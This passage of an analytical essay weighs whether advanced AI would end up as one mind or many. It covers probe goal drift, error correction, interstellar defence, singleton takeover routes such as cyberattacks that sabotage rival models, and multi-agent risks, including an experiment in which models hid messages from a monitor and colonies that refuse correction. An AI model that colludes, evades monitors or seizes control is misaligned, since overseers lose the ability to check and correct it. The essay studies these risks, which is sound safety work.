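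Kowald accepts that engineers could prevent this with more precise manufacturing, just as living cells avoid a similar breakdown. But precision takes time, and Kowald argues that builders who live for a few thousand years at most would choose faster, less accurate probes. AIs that expected to last for millions of years would have much less reason to make that choice.

Selection could then favor copies that put their own growth first. Suppose each probe takes 500 years to travel five light-years and another 500 to build its successors. A careful lineage also spends 100 years at each star checking its goals, while a hasty one skips the check. By the time the careful probes have spread 500 light-years, the hasty ones have spread 550, so they reach new stars first. A single lineage that stops checking is enough to start this process, and it can take over the frontier without attacking anyone.

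### The comparison with cancer

In the San Diego talk, Millidge predicted "mind cancer", in which copies put their own growth first. Methods for aligning successors, or making them pursue the intended goals, would defend against it as the body defends against cancer. Millidge expects that how well these methods work and how fast copies diverge will determine how large a realm with one set of values can become. An AI that expected a distant probe to diverge too far might decide not to send it.

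As a simple example, suppose the home system can correct a colony once per signal round trip and will accept a 1% chance that the colony's goals drift too far between corrections. If the chance of such drift is one in 100,000 per year, the round trip can take 1,000 years, so the realm can extend 500 light-years from home. If the copies think a thousand times faster and their goals drift a thousand times faster too, it can extend only half a light-year, which isn't far enough to reach another star. This also depends on the colony accepting the correction, which it might refuse if its goals had already drifted.

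People who study self-copying probes have debated the same danger for decades. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes a 1983 argument by Carl Sagan and William Newman that no wise civilization would build such probes, because a mutated one might turn the whole galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley replies that a probe could include a checksum, a number calculated from its data that reveals any change, and that defective copies would never start working. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. The cells of a human body go through about 100,000 times that many divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer.

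This comparison is less reassuring if the probes establish colonies. With 100,000 copies at each star, the number of replications would match the number of cell divisions, and the colonies might go on copying for billions of years. A body also detects and attacks its own cancerous cells, while a warning about a bad copy near another star takes years to arrive.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes combining error correction with a limit on the number of generations, similar to the limit on how many times most human cells can divide. If each generation travelled five light-years, fifty generations would reach 250 light-years from home. But cancer cells get around the limit on division, so the probes' generation counter would need its own protection against mutation.

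Probes could also police one another. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) studies probes that mutate into predators of other probes. It suggests that a probe might still recognize another as its own kind after a small mutation. That tolerance would be dangerous if each probe compared its offspring only with itself, because many small changes could add up. Comparing every generation with the original design would avoid this. Wiley doubts that predators could stop the expansion anyway, because the other probes would be spreading in every direction at full speed and the predators would have to stop to reproduce.

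### How copies could stay the same

A colony doesn't have to wait for corrections from home. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to stop an organization's goals from changing even if its individual AIs sometimes drift:

- Like Shulman's superorganisms, the colony can regularly reset its members to a saved state that has passed many tests.
- AIs that have learned a lot can work under the supervision of copies that have learned less and are therefore less likely to have changed.
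- Several copies with slightly different backgrounds can judge an important decision separately and follow the majority.
- For a difficult question, the colony can start up a saved copy of the original AI, brief it and ask for its opinion.

The saved copy is particularly useful over long distances. It lets a colony at Alpha Centauri ask what its founder would have wanted without waiting 8.7 years for an answer.

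Copies with the same goals also need fewer messages than rivals do, since they have nothing to bargain over and can often work out what the others will choose. For example, two colonies could agree before leaving home that each will settle the stars nearest to it, so that they don't both send ships to the same empty star.

All of this requires a reliable record of the original goals. A reply in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* estimates what it would take to keep one petabyte (10^15 bytes) intact for a billion years. Hippke allows the same amount for the contents of a human brain, so the record could be an entire mind. The estimate assumes that each stored bit has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping each day. A computer stores several copies of each bit and, once a day, resets them all to the majority value.

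With three copies of each bit, an error survives only if two copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)², or about 7 × 10^-22 for each original bit. A petabyte contains 8 × 10^15 bits and a billion years contain 3.65 × 10^11 days, so about two million errors would survive over that time. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, which is far less likely.

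| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Each bit has flipped about five times on average, so the data are useless |
| 3 | About two million errors |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Earthquakes and other accidents can destroy all five copies at once, so the colony would also keep a full set at each of five sites. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day and the colony could replace it within a day, the chance of ever losing all five together would be about 0.04%. The copies would take up 25 petabytes in total, which is practical for a few essential files. The sites have to be fairly close together, though, because fetching a replacement from another star would take years.

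The calculation treats the failures as independent. A design fault that affected every site at the same time could still destroy the record.

### Why a perfect record isn't enough

Error correction keeps the data the same, but it can't ensure that everyone interprets it the same way. Churches that share a Bible have disagreed for centuries about what it requires. Suppose two colonies each carry the instruction "protect human beings". One meets uploaded human minds and decides they count as human, while the other meets similar minds and decides they are only recordings. Both copies of the instruction still match the original exactly, but the colonies now want to protect different beings.

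A saved mind can answer questions that a sentence can't, but it has the same problem to a lesser degree. It has to learn about a new situation before judging it, and its opinion may depend on which facts it hears first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them discuss the case. They would also prefer one central interpretation of complicated goals, because separate interpreters might gradually develop different values and come into conflict. But they note that the speed of light limits how far away a central interpreter can be useful. Each distant colony would need its own interpreter for urgent questions.

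Majority votes can't catch a mistake that every copy makes. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a civilization that wants to produce as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds an apparent way to produce twice as much with the same resources, but the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that most of the AIs share. They might approve the change by a large majority without altering a single bit of their stored goals. In the debate about *The control problem*, a critic similarly objects that people treat error-correcting codes as if they worked at every level of a system.

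The most cautious response is to forbid any reasoning that might change the copies' values, or even to stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues say that a sufficiently conservative organization could do this, though they hope few would want to. The colonies might stay united but be unable to deal with new problems. They would also be poorly prepared for a rival that had kept learning.

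I think lasting unity is possible in principle, but copies would have to sacrifice a lot to maintain it. The strongest methods limit what copies learn and how they change, and a colony near an unfamiliar star would have good reasons to learn new things and change in response.

### Could nearby copies merge again?

Copies that live close together might converge instead of drifting apart, if Hippke is right that well-connected digital minds tend to become one. Hippke adds that the same could happen to minds that travel and meet again.

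Convergence would depend on whether the minds could exchange new thoughts as fast as they produced them. Suppose a mind of 10^15 bytes changes 1% of its contents in each subjective year. At 1,000 times human speed, it would produce 10^16 bytes of changes per calendar year. A gigabit-per-second link could send only about two-fifths of this one mind's changes. Much faster links would be easy to build within a building. Bandwidth is much scarcer between stars because, without relay stations, doubling the distance cuts the data rate to a quarter.

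If nearby minds did merge this way, an AI that spread across the galaxy might become a collection of local minds, each unified within its own star system and gradually diverging from the others.

### Would distant groups fight?

Even if distant groups came to want different things, war might not be worth fighting. In an analysis presented in Wiblin's *War in space*, Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender would have a strong advantage in a war between civilizations that each control a whole galaxy.

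The attacker's fastest weapon would be a laser powered by many stars. At 10^35 watts, it could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about two milliseconds. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't fit the figures he gives.) The target would have no warning, because the first sign of the attack would be the beam itself. But the attacker would have to predict the target's position from light that left it long before.

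Missiles could carry sensors and correct their course, but they travel more slowly than light, so a defender who saw the launch would have some warning.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of the information used to aim a laser | Warning of a missile at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth to Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
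| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

A defender could use these delays to evade attack. If a space habitat changed its speed by one meter per second, it could be about 275,000 kilometers from its expected position after 8.7 years. An attacker with a beam 600 kilometers wide would have to fire at more than 800,000 places to be sure of hitting it. After 5 million years, the number would be about 3 × 10^17. Planets and stars are much easier targets because their orbits are predictable.

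Deflecting a missile also takes far less energy than launching one. Accelerating one kilogram to 90% of light speed takes at least 1.2 × 10^17 joules, as much as a 28-megaton bomb releases. Light striking it from the side could push it sideways at one meter per second with about 7 × 10^8 joules, less than a hundred-millionth as much. A week later, it would be 600 kilometers off target. The real advantage would be smaller, since most of the light might miss and the missile could steer back. Wiblin therefore suggests that defenders would also use lasers to blind its sensors.

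An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival, and its exhaust would make it visible for thousands of years. Wiblin argues that even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by using and defending its own galaxy's resources than by attacking its neighbors. He expects galaxies mostly to stay with whoever settles them first. The exceptions would be cases where the attackers hated the other civilization enough to accept the losses, or where the defenders were young or unprepared.

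The case is much weaker between neighboring stars. A defender at Alpha Centauri might have only 16 days to stop a missile, and a laser's aim would be less than nine years out of date. In Millidge's analysis, the defender has only a slight advantage at this range. Groups of copies that drifted apart within one galaxy could therefore have more to fear from each other than from another galaxy. A divided civilization might also be easier for a united enemy to conquer, so even copies that don't mind some drift have a reason to prevent a split.

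There are other reasons to doubt that defense would win. The most efficient structures for collecting energy might be too large to dodge, so their owners would have to choose between wasting energy and being easy to hit. A weapon that started a chain reaction, for instance by making a star explode, could do far more damage than its own energy alone could. The comparison of lasers, missiles and ships also leaves out hacking. A copy that turned hostile would know a lot about how its former partners think, and it could send them a harmful message at the speed of light using very little energy.

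Defense would also limit the size of minds. A large mind can think quickly only if its parts are packed close together, but a dense group of computers is an easier target than the same computers scattered over many changing orbits. A civilization that feared attack would therefore have a reason to split its largest minds into smaller ones, even if all the minds shared the same goals.

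## What would one mind or many mean for human safety?

Distance gives rivals on the same planet almost no protection from one another, though it would help protect rival galaxies. Light crosses the Earth in about 43 milliseconds, so an AI that acted at human speed could direct affairs worldwide from one place, and a much faster one could station copies of itself wherever it needed quick decisions. Heat wouldn't prevent this either, because the AI could run in thousands of ordinary data centers.

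Physical limits therefore wouldn't prevent one AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage on Earth. Whether one could do so depends mainly on how fast it improves and what its rivals do.

### Could one AI pull ahead of all the others?

Millidge compares the leader's head start with the time it takes an AI to double its capabilities by improving itself. If a doubling takes six months, a three-month head start makes the leader only 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival. If a doubling takes a week, the same head start makes it about 8,000 times as capable. This ratio stays constant if both sides improve at the same steady rate, grows if each improvement makes the next one come faster, and shrinks if improvements get harder to find.

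Early theorists often imagined doublings in hours or seconds, since computer chips perform billions of steps per second. Millidge points out that today's models write at most a few thousand tokens per second, and that training a successor takes three to six months. An AI might improve faster than that by rewriting the software around its model or by learning without retraining, but new chips and power plants would still take months or years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once the total research effort of AIs matches that of people, it could keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would mean a fivefold advantage in research effort, which is large but not unbeatable.

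The leader would also have to turn its lead into control before the others caught up. Millidge considers a cyberattack the most obvious way to do this, because an AI inside a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or quietly introduce errors into them. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long if the lead were only a few months.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model this as a race. The first AI prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it reaches the same stage. The first AI ends up in sole control if

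attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defense takes 3 and the lag is 60. The first AI attacks long before the second can defend itself. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is only 15, the defense is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive.

This simple version has one attacker and one defender, but weaker rivals could join forces. Millidge uses the strategy game *Civilization* as an example. Each conquest gives a player more resources for the next, so an early leader usually becomes unstoppable against the game's built-in opponents. Human opponents anticipate this and form alliances against the leader.

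Suppose the leading AI has 30 units of computing power and seven rivals have 10 each. It could defeat any one of them but not all seven together. The rivals would have to act soon, because if the leader doubles its computing power every year and theirs grows by half, it will overtake their combined total in just under three years. On Earth they could exchange proposals in a fraction of a second, but agreement might take much longer, because each would prefer to let the others do the fighting.

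*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates a slower route to dominance, in which two economic blocs compete and one has a head start in AI. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. In about a fifth, the gap between the blocs tended to close, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. This happened in 39 to 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 58 to 62% of runs with a two-year one, depending on how quickly investment responded.

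These percentages are not forecasts, partly because they depend on the range of settings Sytsma chose. Five-eighths of the range for one setting made the gap in AI quality tend to widen on its own, and 96% of the extreme cases had a value from that part of the range. In those cases, it was usually too late to act once the leader was five times as rich. Even severe restrictions on the leader's chips and infrastructure then prevented a 100-fold gap only 12% of the time, compared with 93% in the other extreme cases. The model also leaves out alliances, and wealth alone doesn't let a bloc control the others.

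A leader can also lose its advantage in more ordinary ways. *Paths to singleton* notes that secrets leak, and that rivals can catch up quickly by working on methods they know work. The leader might also earn more by renting out its AI than by keeping it to itself. Millidge tentatively expects several powerful AIs rather than one, but calls any confident prediction foolhardy.

### The case for a singleton

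In 2005, Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not, partly because human societies have tended to combine into larger units, from bands and chiefdoms to nation-states and international organizations. He also argued that a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and prevent a race to colonize space in which competitors use up the resources they are competing for. It could also steer evolution away from harmful traits.

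The danger is that the singleton might be bad. Bostrom points out that when a single state adopts a ruinous system, other states can overtake it, take in some of its people, or inspire reformers. A bad singleton would have no neighbors to do any of this. A good singleton could reduce the risk by keeping a variety of societies within it, but people would first have to create a good one.

An AI that did exactly what its makers wanted could still be dangerous if it had no rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to take over. It recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organization with ultimate power would attract ruthless people to compete for its top positions. It also lists first-strike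 instability among the dangers, since rival powers already have weapons that could destroy civilization. A country might attack first if it expected an enemy's AI to leave it helpless soon.

### One gamble or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, or sharing humanity's values. If a single AI takes over, there is a 90% chance that it is misaligned. In a large population, about 10% of the AIs would be aligned, and people might survive by joining coalitions, as small states do.

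This argument depends on how many aligned AIs people need, and on whether AIs go wrong independently of one another. The last three columns of the table give the chance that people are safe under different assumptions, if all the AIs are equally powerful.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | Share that must be aligned | One AI | 1,000 unrelated AIs | 1,000 copies of one AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
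| 10% | 5% | 10% | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | Nearly 0% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | Nearly 100% | 60% |

A large population makes the outcome more predictable, which helps only if enough of the AIs are aligned. In the second row, people would be better off with a single AI. Adding copies of the same AI doesn't help in any row, because they share the same flaws. A population of AIs from rival companies would probably fall between copies and unrelated AIs, since the companies use similar methods and training data.

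The share of AIs that must be aligned to keep people safe depends largely on whether attack is easier than defense. If one hostile AI could release an unstoppable plague, even 99% wouldn't be enough. If defense is at least as easy, aligned AIs could contain the others, much as societies live with some criminals. For cyberattacks, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Defenders may gain the advantage when they have the resources to find and fix nearly all the flaws.

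Having many AIs may also give people more chances to correct mistakes. Millidge argues that the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed if asked to make GPT-4 safe without ever seeing it or its predecessors. Developers found workable methods through years of trial and error. A single alignment failure may be final if the first very powerful AI takes over, but if that AI is only one of many, its developers can learn from the failure and do better with the next. A single developer can also learn from a series of weaker systems, though, so the benefit comes from making mistakes while they are still survivable.

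A world of many AIs may also get less safe over time, because selection could favor AIs that spend nothing on people, which would shrink the aligned share. Such a world may not last, either. *Paths to singleton* assumes that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but that a singleton never turns back. If the chance of turning into a singleton were 1% a year, the probability of it happening within a century would be 63%.

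Some safety measures affect how many AIs there are. Millidge gives the example of defenses that stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging its rivals. The same defenses would stop an aligned AI from disabling misaligned ones, and so make a world of many AIs more likely. Whether that is good depends on whether a world with one AI or a world with many is more dangerous.

### How groups of AIs can fail

People could come to harm even if every AI did what its owner wanted, because the owners may want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of AIs can fail:

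- Miscoordination: AIs with the same goal get in one another's way.
- Conflict: AIs with different goals end up with a result that is worse than one they could have reached together.
- Collusion: AIs cooperate where people need them to compete or to check on one another.

The researchers tested miscoordination by training one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following the American convention, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers chose conventions that clashed, the test shows that such failures can happen but not how common they would be. They expect these failures to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating.

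As evidence that AIs might come into conflict, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite games in which agents use up a shared resource, and a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models in the war game showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. This is weak evidence about what today's AIs would do in a real crisis, because those models are now old and an AI loses nothing in a simulated war. But whatever the model, AIs loyal to two hostile governments may still fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that people could die as bystanders, and they think a world of many AIs is safer only if lasting conflict is rare.

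Evidence from outside the laboratory is strongest for collusion. In 2017, many German gas stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. Assad and colleagues found that its adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The programs seem to have learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense.

More capable AIs might collude against the people who supervise them. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable monitor would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Such collusion is a problem for any safety plan that uses one AI to check another, and it means that having many AIs doesn't guarantee many independent checks.

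AIs might avoid war with each other through an agreement that leaves people with almost nothing. Millidge suggests that rival AIs could avoid a long stalemate by dividing resources according to how powerful each one is. People would then get a share only if they still had some power, or if some AIs bargained for them.

Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many AIs, such as greater robustness and a wider spread of power. Their report therefore describes what could go wrong with many AIs, but it can't show that a single AI would be safer.

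### Rules for a market of AIs

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose ways to prevent some of these failures. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a "patchwork AGI", a network of specialized agents that could together do what no member could do alone. Developers who tested each agent separately might not notice when the network as a whole became dangerous.

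*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that if nothing changes, such a network is likely to form by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market instead. Each agent would have to meet basic safety standards, supervisors would monitor the whole market, and owners would be legally responsible for harm. Here are some of the market's rules and their weak points.

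| Rule | How it would work | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulation | Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and people approve important actions | Every useful channel is also a possible way out, and people can't check millions of actions |
| Taxes | An agent pays for the harm it does to others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text | Regulators have to estimate the harm, and repetition is sometimes useful |
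| Deposits | An agent puts up assets before a risky job and loses them if it is malicious or negligent | The AI that judges the case could be fooled |
| Circuit breakers | Activity slows or stops when warning signs appear | Agents may learn to stay just below the trigger, so it has to be secret |
| Identity | Each agent has an unforgeable ID linked to a legal owner | Responsibility is hard to assign when many agents contribute to one result |
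| Limits on concentration | No agent or group may gain too much computing power | Someone has to be strong enough to enforce this |

Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. The certificates would work only if customers cared about safety or had to buy from certified agents.

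The evidence for these rules comes mostly from human institutions, such as stock exchanges that halt trading during a crash. The closest support among AI agents comes from CoopEval, in which contracts and mediators restored cooperation in small games. Tomašev and colleagues report no tests of their market and acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed. Signal delay would also matter a little. An order to stop takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth through optical fiber. In that time, an agent that acts every millisecond could take 100 more actions, so each region would need its own circuit breakers.

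The last row of the table raises a harder problem. An enforcer would have to be at least as strong as the largest group of AIs to stop it from taking over, and one that could restrain any group would be close to a singleton. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the enforcement system and use it as a weapon. Many AIs might therefore be safe only as long as one institution stayed trustworthy.

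### Why physics doesn't settle the question

A thousand data centers spread around the Earth could all run copies of one AI that doesn't care about people, a thousand different AIs that keep one another in check, or a thousand that are at war. The signal delays, energy supply and heat could be identical in all three cases, but the danger to people would be very different.

A singleton can consist of many minds, so the limit that the speed of light puts on the size of a mind doesn't protect people from a dominant AI. That limit also doesn't show that people need a single AI in charge to keep the peace, because many minds won't necessarily fight.

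Distance will matter more if AIs leave the solar system. Millidge argues that an AI able to stop its rivals from launching probes could end up with most of the reachable universe, because a well-established colony in a distant galaxy would be very hard to conquer. The AI might have to keep up the blockade for thousands or millions of years, until its own colonies were secure. If many AIs launched probes instead, distance would protect the colonies that treated people well, but also make it very hard to rescue people from those that didn't.
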